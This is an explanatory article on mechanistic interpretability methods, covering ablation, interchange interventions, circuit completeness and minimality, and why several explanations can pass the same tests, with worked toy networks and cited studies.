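# Why several mechanistic explanations fit one neural network: equivalent mechanisms or weak tests

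## How explanations of a network are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but it produces no description of the procedure the network has learned, so researchers try to work it out. They propose an explanation, then test it by changing the network's internal values and comparing the effects with the explanation's predictions.

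Each unit in the network takes a numerical value for a given input, called its *activation*, which depends on the activations in earlier layers. Researchers choose whether to divide the network into small *components*, such as single neurons, or larger ones, such as attention heads, which in a language model carry information from one position in the text to another. *Connections* pass the output of one component to later ones. A *circuit* is a subset of the components and connections that, according to some explanation, produces a given behaviour.

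A *mechanistic explanation* identifies which algorithm a network runs and which parts of the network carry out each step. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "what" and the "where". An explanation can be right about the algorithm but wrong about where it runs, or the reverse. Their example is a vision model that recognises rectangles. The "what" might be to detect edges, detect right angles, and check that there are four of them. The "where" is the list of neurons that carry out each step.

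*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and its task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one left over. The proposed circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups, each with a different job.

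### Ablation

*Ablating* a component means overwriting its activation while the network runs and seeing what changes in the output. There are three common choices of replacement value.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. It is simple, but Wang and colleagues object that 0 is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, and a zero would then disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task.

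*Mean ablation* replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the mean would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the information needed for the task.

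*Resample ablation* replaces a component's activation with its activation on another actual input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved one, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts share their language and grammar, so only components that deal with the landmark should make a difference. The test therefore misses components that the change of landmark does not affect, including any that only encode that the answer should be a place.

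The choice of replacement for the parts outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits scores better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of published circuits for others. They replaced everything outside each circuit and scored it by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's. They then checked how well it reproduced the behaviour on fresh prompts. On a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, the circuit that did worse on fresh prompts had the better score in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. The fresh-prompt check also used resampling, which biases this comparison in favour of resampling. Even under resampling, among circuits found by four automated search methods, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2%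 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They attribute these errors partly to the remaining components receiving inputs unlike those they get in the intact network.

### Interchange interventions

Ablation shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. To test a hypothesis about what the component computes, researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They replace the component's activation with its activation on another input, as in resample ablation, and check whether a proposed algorithm correctly predicts the network's new output.

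*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 records whether the first pair matches, Y2 records whether the second does, and the output is True when Y1 and Y2 agree. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer stand for Y1 and the next four for Y2.

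1. Choose a *base input*: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is False.
2. Choose a *source input*: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Here only the second pair matches, and the output is again False.
3. Run the network on the base input, but give the four neurons for Y2 the activations they had on the source input.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Y1 stays True, Y2 becomes True, and the predicted output is True. Compare this with the network's output, which is also True.

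Neither input yields True by itself. If the swap had only carried over the source input's answer, the network would have output False and the prediction would have failed.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such predictions that come out right. Over n interventions, with base inputs bᵢ, source inputs sᵢ and swapped variables Vᵢ,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b_i;\,V_i\leftarrow s_i)=A(b_i;\,V_i\leftarrow s_i)\,\big]$$

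Here N is the network's output on the base input when the activations that represent Vᵢ take their values from the source input, and A is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. In the shapes example there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. The network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, so IIA is 1. Large networks have too many possible pairs to test them all, so researchers test a sample.

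The formula compares only final outputs. An interpretability researcher posting as Erik on the Alignment Forum points out that an IIA of 100% therefore does not establish that the proposed intermediate steps exist in the network. In the extreme case where the network and the algorithm always give the same constant output, any proposed intermediate steps get an IIA of 100%.

### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness, minimality

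Researchers consider four properties when judging a circuit. In the table, M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average performance on the task when everything outside C is ablated. M∖C is the network without the circuit, K is a set of components in the circuit, and v is a single component in the circuit.

| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Does the circuit produce the behaviour without the rest of the network? | F(C) is close to F(M) |
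| Necessity | Does the network need the circuit for the behaviour? | F(M∖C) is far below F(M) |
| Completeness | Does the circuit include everything the network uses for the behaviour? | F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every K |
| Minimality | Does every component in the circuit contribute? | For every v there is a K such that removing v from C∖K changes performance a good deal |

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two logic gates. If an output needs both components A and B (an AND gate), ablating A destroys the behaviour, so A is necessary, but A alone cannot produce it. If the output needs only one of them (an OR gate), A is sufficient, but ablating it changes nothing because B is still there. An experimenter who ablates one component at a time would therefore see no effect in the OR case and might conclude that neither component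 contributes.

The completeness test detects explanations that leave out a redundant mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that runs two identical circuits in parallel and performs the task if either one succeeds (an OR). An explanation that includes only the first circuit would fail the test. When that circuit is removed from both the explanation and the network, nothing remains of the explanation, but the network still performs the task using the second circuit.

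The IOI circuit did much better on the sufficiency test than on the completeness test. Performance here is the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong name. The full model averages 3.56, and the circuit's 26 heads alone fall short of that by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of them, produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. A simpler circuit, which lacked two of the seven groups, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would be the better choice on sufficiency alone, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

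Minimality is less clear-cut than it sounds. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses of it, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ computes x₂
- v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁
- v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ is always 0

The symbol ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network XORs all six components together, the duplicates cancel, and the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁, …, v₅} is minimal in the weakest sense, which requires only that at least one component be indispensable. Every component of {v₁, v₂, v₃} is indispensable on its own, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves a sufficient circuit. Neither component of {v₂, v₄} can be removed, alone or with the other. The smallest sufficient circuit is {v₁}.

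Even all four tests together need not single out one circuit. In the example network, which is contrived, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no component in common, but both pass every test. Each is sufficient because it computes x₂ by itself, and necessary because the remaining components cancel to 0 when it is removed. Each is complete because removing any part of it changes the circuit's output and the network's output in the same way. Both also pass the minimality test in the table. Yet they describe different computations, since {v₁} reads off x₂ directly and {v₂, v₄} recovers it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂.

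### Two ways of working

Researchers look for explanations in two ways, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". The field's benchmarks follow the same division. *MIB* (2025), by Mueller and colleagues, has one track for finding circuits and another for locating the variables of an algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes the scoring. Circuits are scored on how well they match the model's behaviour across a range of circuit sizes, and proposed variables are scored on whether intervening on them changes the output in the expected way.

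In the first approach, a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it, for instance by looking at which inputs activate each component most strongly. The search is now largely automatic. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure that starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a prompt where the task is absent, and measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the intact model. If the increase is less than a threshold τ, the procedure permanently removes the connection. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. On the task with the years, the procedure kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand.

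That reduction is impressive, but the result may not be the only possible circuit. Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order of visiting connections affected the outcome. Pruning one element at a time also does not guarantee the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the procedure can repeat until no single component can be removed and still stop at a circuit like {v₁, v₂, v₃} above, from which two components could be removed together.

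In the second approach, a researcher proposes an algorithm and then searches for the activations that carry its variables. Nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to try, so researchers usually write down a few candidates by hand. The search then needs an *alignment map*, the function that specifies which activations stand for which variable. In the shapes example, the map simply assigned four neurons to each variable, but a variable in a trained network may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things.

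*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of these interventions. An invertible map φ converts a layer's activations h into an equal number of new coordinates and assigns a separate group of them to each variable. To intervene on a variable, the experimenter computes φ(h) for the base input and the source input, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network run on. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns φ by adjusting it until the interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues stress that the definition does not require linear maps and that more flexible maps reach higher IIA.

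Several explanations of the same behaviour often pass the same tests, whichever method researchers use. Either the network contains several mechanisms that each produce the behaviour, or the tests are too weak to reject the wrong explanations.

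## Two reasons why several explanations can pass

Whether experimenters can tell two explanations apart depends on which parts of the network they may overwrite, with what values and on which inputs, and on what they may record afterwards. Swapping single neurons could separate, in one trial, some explanations that swapping whole layers cannot. Any conclusion about why several explanations pass therefore holds only for a particular class of permitted interventions, which researchers need to state.

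Suppose two rival explanations have passed every test so far. The tests are *weak* if at least one of them is false and a permitted intervention that nobody has tried would reject it. The network contains *several mechanisms* if the mechanisms described in both explanations are present and each can produce the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A description of neurons and a description of an algorithm can both be right because they differ in level of abstraction. But explanations that locate two copies of one mechanism in different places also count as incompatible, so finding many incompatible explanations is not by itself evidence that any of them is false.

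He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, put a number on what a class of interventions can establish. Each permitted action *a* has a probability distribution of outcomes, P. Take a claim about a network with mechanism θ, and let H be the set of mechanisms that would make the claim false. The *information distance* is

$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'\in H}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

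Here w_a is the share of trials in which the experimenter takes action *a*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly evidence builds up that outcomes drawn from one distribution did not come from another. D* is the evidence per trial against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, when the experimenter divides the trials among the actions optimally. If D* is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim. If D* is positive, consider a procedure that always asserts the claim when it is true and asserts it with probability at most α when it is false. This procedure needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

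He and colleagues compare a feedback network of four noisy units with a chain of units without feedback. At a certain delay the two respond identically to every input, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell which one is being tested. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

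### An example with two units

Networks A and B each copy an input x, which is 0 or 1, into two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. A outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5, and B outputs 1 when h₁ exceeds 0.5. Both networks therefore output x, and their hidden units have the same activations on every input. They differ only in whether the output depends on h₂.

The two competing explanations are "h₁ carries x" and "h₂ carries x". Both use the same algorithm, which stores x in one variable and then outputs it, but the variable is in a different unit in each. If either explanation is correct, an interchange intervention on the unit it names should make the output equal the source input.

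When an experimenter swaps both units together, the output follows the source for all four pairs of base and source inputs in both networks. Both rival explanations predict this result, because each one's unit is among those swapped, so the experiment rejects neither. It also doesn't distinguish network A from network B.

Swapping one unit at a time gives different results:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | A, swap h₁ | A, swap h₂ | B, swap h₁ | B, swap h₂ |
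|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | | | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 |

In B, "h₁ carries x" passes perfectly. "h₂ carries x" scores 2/4, the same as any swap with no effect, because the prediction is right whenever base and source are equal. The second explanation is false because the output does not use h₂, even though h₂ always equals x and x can be read from it. The joint swap was a weak test because it missed this error, which swapping single units reveals.

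In A, both rival explanations score 3/4. Each fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because the swapped unit becomes 0 but the other unit stays at 1 and keeps the output at 1.

Ablation shows that in A, either unit alone is sufficient for the behaviour and neither is necessary. The network still outputs x when only one of h₁ and h₂ is set to 0, but it always outputs 0 when both are. In B, h₁ is both sufficient and necessary, and h₂ is neither.

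The complete explanation of A is therefore "h₁ or h₂". An algorithm that keeps two copies of x, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1, correctly predicts every result for A in the table. The explanation "h₁ carries x" is correct if it means that h₁ can produce the behaviour, but wrong if it means that h₁ alone does so. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a valid explanation to yield testable predictions, and "h₁ carries x" does so only once its proponents specify which meaning they intend.

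A strict pass mark hides the difference between a partly true explanation and a false one. Under the strict definition of causal abstraction, for example, an algorithm either matches the network or does not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this definition excludes explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour. If only 4/4 counts as a pass, "h₁ carries x" fails in A just as "h₂ carries x" fails in B. A researcher who then rejected both rival explanations for A would have rejected the whole mechanism.

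The score of 3/4 is also ambiguous by itself. A third network might output 1 only when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5, so it needs both units. Swapping either unit alone again gives 3/4, but the failure now occurs when the base is 0 and the source is 1. The experimenter has to look at which pairs fail, or run the ablations, to tell whether either unit is enough or both are needed.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Removing the signal from a normal run can reveal every input to an AND gate, but not every input to an OR gate. Restoring the signal in a corrupted run reveals every input to the OR gate but can miss some inputs to the AND gate. Most circuit searches remove the signal, so they tend to miss alternatives like those in A.

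Philosophers call the situation in A *causal overdetermination*, in which an event has several causes that are each sufficient (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). In a standard example that Mueller (2024) uses in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Mueller thinks such cases are rare in everyday life but common in neural networks, where many neurons in a layer act at once and some have similar effects.

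### When contributions add up

Real networks usually have graded outputs, which makes it harder to count their mechanisms. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as one where the model must think of "Simba" to reach the answer "Scar". For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question whose answer is "Simba". This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

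For questions where the full group changed the answer, Yavuz looked for two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the answer alone. He found such pairs for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

The neurons' effects in these models mostly added up, so the disjoint subsets may not be separate mechanisms for the shift. A scaled sum of the individual effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. The disjoint subsets also appeared mainly where the model had only a small preference for the right answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's score for that answer led by less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, since he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

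One would expect this pattern if many neurons each push the answer a little. Any few of them can overturn a small lead, so two separate groups can each be sufficient, but overturning a large lead takes most of them. The two-unit networks behave the same way. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the requirement from either unit to both, although the units themselves stay the same. Two disjoint sufficient sets may therefore be parts of one mechanism that adds their contributions, and it seems wrong to count them as two mechanisms unless each acts separately all the way to the output.

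### Degeneracy and redundancy

If a network contains several mechanisms, they may be different or copies of the same one. Biologists call the case where they differ *degeneracy*. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They cite the genetic code and the immune system as examples and argue that the property is found throughout biology.

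*Redundancy* means having several copies of the same thing. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, uses boats to distinguish it from degeneracy. A boat with two engines is redundant, while a boat with sails and oars is degenerate, because the two propel it in different ways.

Network A is redundant in this sense because h₁ and h₂ are copies. The six-component network of Hadad and colleagues is degenerate because its circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} compute x₂ in different ways. A researcher who describes A's mechanism as "h₁ or h₂" has described one algorithm with a duplicate unit, but would have to describe two algorithms for the six-component network.

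Wider testing can separate the two cases. According to *Networked buffering*, an article on robustness in biological systems, copies respond alike under all conditions, whereas degenerate components do so only under some. In a hypothetical example from Mueller, one neuron in a language model detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, where both kinds of term occur together, the first two neurons have nearly the same effect and could be mistaken for copies. Prompts with only political terms would activate only the second.

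This makes a failed test harder to interpret. Suppose the explanation "the geography neuron predicts the country" passes on the narrow prompts but fails on purely political ones. The explanation might be false, or it might be true of one degenerate mechanism that doesn't handle political prompts. To tell which, the researcher would have to return to the narrow prompts and check whether the geography neuron alone is sufficient there.

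A mechanism can also be present without being active. Some attention heads, known as backup heads, take over only when others fail. They count as a mechanism under the definition above because they can produce the behaviour.

### Different notation and unstable searches

Researchers can end up with several explanations for two further reasons that are easy to mistake for weak tests or several mechanisms.

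First, the explanations may describe a single mechanism in different notation. In network B, one researcher might write that h₁ carries x and the network outputs it. Another might write that h₁ carries "not x", with a high activation standing for 0, and that the network outputs the opposite. Though they look contradictory, both accounts imply the same outcome for every possible intervention, so no test can separate them, however thorough it is. When Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in small networks, they therefore ignored variants that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

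Two explanations are the same for an experimenter's purposes if a one-to-one translation between their variables makes all their predictions agree. Philosophers may still see a difference. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. This difficulty seldom arises when explanations name different parts of a network, because their predictions usually differ when an experimenter overwrites one part and not the other.

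The other reason is that the search for circuits may be unstable. An automated search can return different circuits on different runs because it used different prompts or tested the connections in a different order. The differences might be noise, but they might also result from redundancy, as the two-unit networks illustrate. If a search prunes units one at a time, as the procedure of Conmy and colleagues does with connections, then in A it removes whichever unit it tests first and keeps the other. In B, it keeps only h₁ in either order.

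Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour contains only one input to each OR gate, and that this can be any of the gate's inputs. Ten OR gates with two inputs each would therefore give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits, and a search for the smallest circuit could return any of them. They attribute the variation between runs to searches that miss part of the OR gates.

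Researchers can investigate the cause by testing every circuit they found on the same new prompts with the same interventions. Circuits that fail were errors of the search. Those that pass are candidates, and researchers can then ask whether several passed because the tests are weak or because the network has several mechanisms.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the analyst's choices matter. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how many components it involved, and 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The random seed, which decided the sample of prompts,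 explained almost none of this disagreement, since 73.1% of pairs still disagreed when the seed was held fixed. Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered the figure to 59.4%. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about the layers.

Mahale also asked whether these circuits were one mechanism described in different ways. He compared which prompts each circuit got right, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.015, so he concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. This rules out mere differences of notation, but it is weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it seems, because the smallest circuits, about a third of the total, got only about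 51% of prompts right. Many of them would fail a sufficiency test, so they are not examples of different explanations passing the same tests.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the task fixed and varied the inputs, their search found structurally distinct circuits that did the same job. They call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits only appear to be specialised for different inputs. The two studies used different models and varied different things, so they may both be right, and finding different circuits is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

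### What to expect as tests are added

If the original tests were weak, stronger ones should rule out the false explanations. This happened in network B as soon as the experimenter swapped single units. If the network contains several mechanisms, more than one candidate should still produce the behaviour by itself, however many tests researchers add. An explanation that combines those mechanisms should also predict the results better than any one of them alone.

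But the survival of several rivals proves nothing if the added tests are also weak. An experimenter could swap both units of network B a thousand more times, and "h₂ carries x" would get a perfect score each time. The score would look more impressive but would be no stronger evidence than it was after four swaps. In He and colleagues' terms, the information distance is 0, and more trials of the same kind cannot raise it.

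A new test helps only if the competing explanations predict different outcomes. When the experimenter swaps h₁ alone, "h₁ carries x" predicts that the output will follow the source, while "only h₂ carries x" predicts that it will stay with the base. These predictions differ in two of the four pairs, but in the other two, base and source are the same, so both predictions must be correct. Those two pairs raise both explanations' scores without testing either one, and a high average over many pairs can hide this.

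Rival explanations can also pass by chance. Researchers commonly estimate how often a circuit succeeds on a batch of prompts and accept it if the estimate clears a threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice in GPT-2-sized models on claims that were false by half a percentage point. These claims passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The interventions here were of the right kind but too few, so more trials solve the problem.

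The claim that a network has several mechanisms therefore needs positive evidence. In network A, this evidence consists of three results: h₁ produces the behaviour when h₂ is ablated, h₂ produces it when h₁ is ablated, and the behaviour disappears when both are ablated. In network B, by contrast, ablating h₁ alone removes the behaviour.

It is much easier to show that a second mechanism exists than that none does, because one working alternative is enough, while a claim that a mechanism is the only one requires ruling out all the others. A study by He and colleagues measured how many interventions it takes to test a similar claim in language models, that no smaller set of attention heads is enough for a task. Ruling out each head on its own in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

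### Is the distinction well posed?

One might object that there is no real distinction between equivalent mechanisms and weak tests. Researchers know every weight of the network, so they can compute its response to any intervention. If two explanations differ in content, they must predict different outcomes for some intervention, and carrying it out would reject at least one of them. On this view, whenever two explanations both survive, the tests were weak and the researchers stopped investigating too early.

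The objection is right about claims of exclusivity. "Only h₁ carries x" and "only h₂ carries x" are both false of network A, as swapping single units shows. But no further test will remove either unit from the correct explanation, because each is sufficient in A, whereas B has only one sufficient unit. Saying that a network contains several mechanisms doesn't imply that contradictory claims about it are all true.

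Knowing the weights also doesn't make the experiments unnecessary. Mueller grants that researchers can fully control the network and see all its values, but points out that they cannot test every combination of components. The attention heads in GPT-2 small alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. He and colleagues add that open weights reduce the work, but there are too many prompts to enumerate, so researchers have to study even a fully visible model through samples.

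The phrase "some intervention" is the harder problem for the objection. A network A′ that outputs 1 when the larger of h₁ and h₂ exceeds 0.5 gives the same output as A whenever each unit is 0 or 1. But if an experimenter sets both units to 0.3, A outputs 1, because their sum is 0.6, and A′ outputs 0. This intervention therefore distinguishes the claim that A adds its units from the claim that A takes the larger one. However, neither unit ever has the value 0.3 on a real input, so it's unclear why the result should matter to someone who wants to know how the network computes x.

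A rule that allowed only states the network reaches by itself would be too strict. In A and B, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so the only states that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping a single unit creates (1, 0) or (0, 1), which no input produces, but without these states nobody could discover that A uses h₂ and B does not. Useful experiments therefore have to put the network into some states that it would not otherwise reach, and researchers disagree about which ones are close enough to normal operation to be informative. An intermediate rule would require each unit to take a value that it has on some real input, but allow new combinations of values. That permits (1, 0) and excludes (0.3, 0.3). However, new combinations can activate dormant pathways, which are routes through the network that play no part in its normal behaviour.

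The choice affects conclusions about actual language models. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to pick the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed it by about 0%. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12, so zero was far outside their normal range. A researcher who permits zero ablation will conclude that the answer depends on these neurons, while one who permits only values from other questions will find no sign that they carry information about any particular capital.

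These conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions, but either would be misleading if stated without the intervention that produced it. The same holds for network A. Each of its units is sufficient when the experimenter sets the other to 0. If the experimenter holds the other at 1 instead, A outputs 1 whatever the input, so neither unit is sufficient. The result of mean ablation depends on the reference inputs. If more than half of them are 1s, the ablated unit's average alone exceeds 0.5, so A always outputs 1. The claim that A contains two mechanisms is therefore true for an experimenter who removes a unit by setting it to 0, but someone who removes it another way may find neither mechanism.

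## What has been proved about the tests

Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that interchange interventions cannot reject any algorithm that solves the task if the alignment map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. For every such algorithm, there is a map under which the network's output matches the algorithm's after every interchange intervention, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

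An algorithm that gives wrong answers would still fail. But researchers use interchange interventions to choose between algorithms that reach the same answers by different steps, and the theorem covers all of those. Its assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
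2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

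Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but concede that the second and third can fail. The second fails in networks that discard information about their inputs. They prove that, ignoring rounding, it holds with probability 1 for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when the weights are random. Two inputs could produce the same internal state only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability zero. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, which may be unable to output certain words, although the researchers cite evidence that this is rare.

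### How the proof works

The proof constructs the map φ one layer at a time. This works because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, so some activation values are always unused.

1. List every pattern of activations that the layer can reach, on any input and after any swaps in earlier layers. The list is countable.
2. Give each pattern new coordinates, chosen so that no two patterns have the same value in any coordinate. A single coordinate is then enough to identify the whole pattern, and with it the value of every variable computed so far.
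3. Assign one coordinate to each variable. The coordinate for Y1 does carry the value of Y1, but it also carries everything else.
4. Swap one coordinate from a source input into a base input. No ordinary run produces the resulting combination, but it contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap.
5. Choose how φ⁻¹ turns this combination back into activations. The choice is free because no ordinary run uses the combination, so pick activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that some exist. Small changes to them leave the output the same, so there are enough for every combination to have its own.

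The finished map contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, like a lookup table. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

A network with two hidden units shows how a map can perform an algorithm's computation. The network copies two input bits, a and b, into h₁ and h₂, and outputs 1 when h₁ exceeds 0.5, so it outputs a and ignores b. A rival algorithm computes Y = a ⊕ b and then outputs Y ⊕ b, which also equals a. This algorithm is a false account of the network because the network never computes an XOR.

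Let φ exchange the points (0, 1) and (1, 1) and leave every other point unchanged. On the four patterns that occur, the first new coordinate equals h₁ ⊕ h₂ and the second equals h₂. Let the first new coordinate stand for Y. With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), the source's first new coordinate is 1, so swapping it into the base gives (1, 0). φ⁻¹ leaves that point unchanged, and the network outputs 1. The algorithm also predicts 1, because Y becomes 1 while b stays 0. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs of base and source, so IIA is 100%. But φ computes the first XOR and φ⁻¹ computes the second.

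No linear map could make the network match the algorithm. With base (0, 0), the algorithm predicts 1 for the sources (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0 for the source (1, 1). Under a linear map, the change in h₁ from swapping in (1, 1) is the sum of the changes from swapping in (1, 0) and (0, 1). If (1, 0) and (0, 1) each lift h₁ above 0.5, then (1, 1) lifts it above 1, and the network outputs 1 where the algorithm predicts 0. In this case, restricting the test to linear maps is enough to reject the false explanation.

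### Untrained language models that pass

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and measured IIA on examples held back from training. Their non-linear maps were small invertible neural networks with up to ten layers.

One experiment used indirect object identification and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to") or ABBA ("A and B … B gave it to"). The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The interventions took place in the middle layer.

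With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, although these models had learned nothing. Even after full training, only the two largest could do the task. The two smallest had a lower IIA after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training may have confined these models' activations to so few directions that it was hard to extract the necessary information with the map.

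For the model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, they compared maps throughout training:

| Alignment map | IIA |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Close to 100% at every stage, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Much the same, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% only as training advances |
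| Linear | Approaches 100% only in the fully trained model, and roughly follows the model's own accuracy |

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they violate the fifth assumption. They can still pass the test because a swap between two different prompts can change the activations, and the map can learn to turn the result into activations that yield the right answer. An untrained model's ordinary answers are still wrong, since applying φ and then φ⁻¹ without a swap changes nothing. A swap also changes nothing if the base and source are the same prompt, so the model gives its usual answer.

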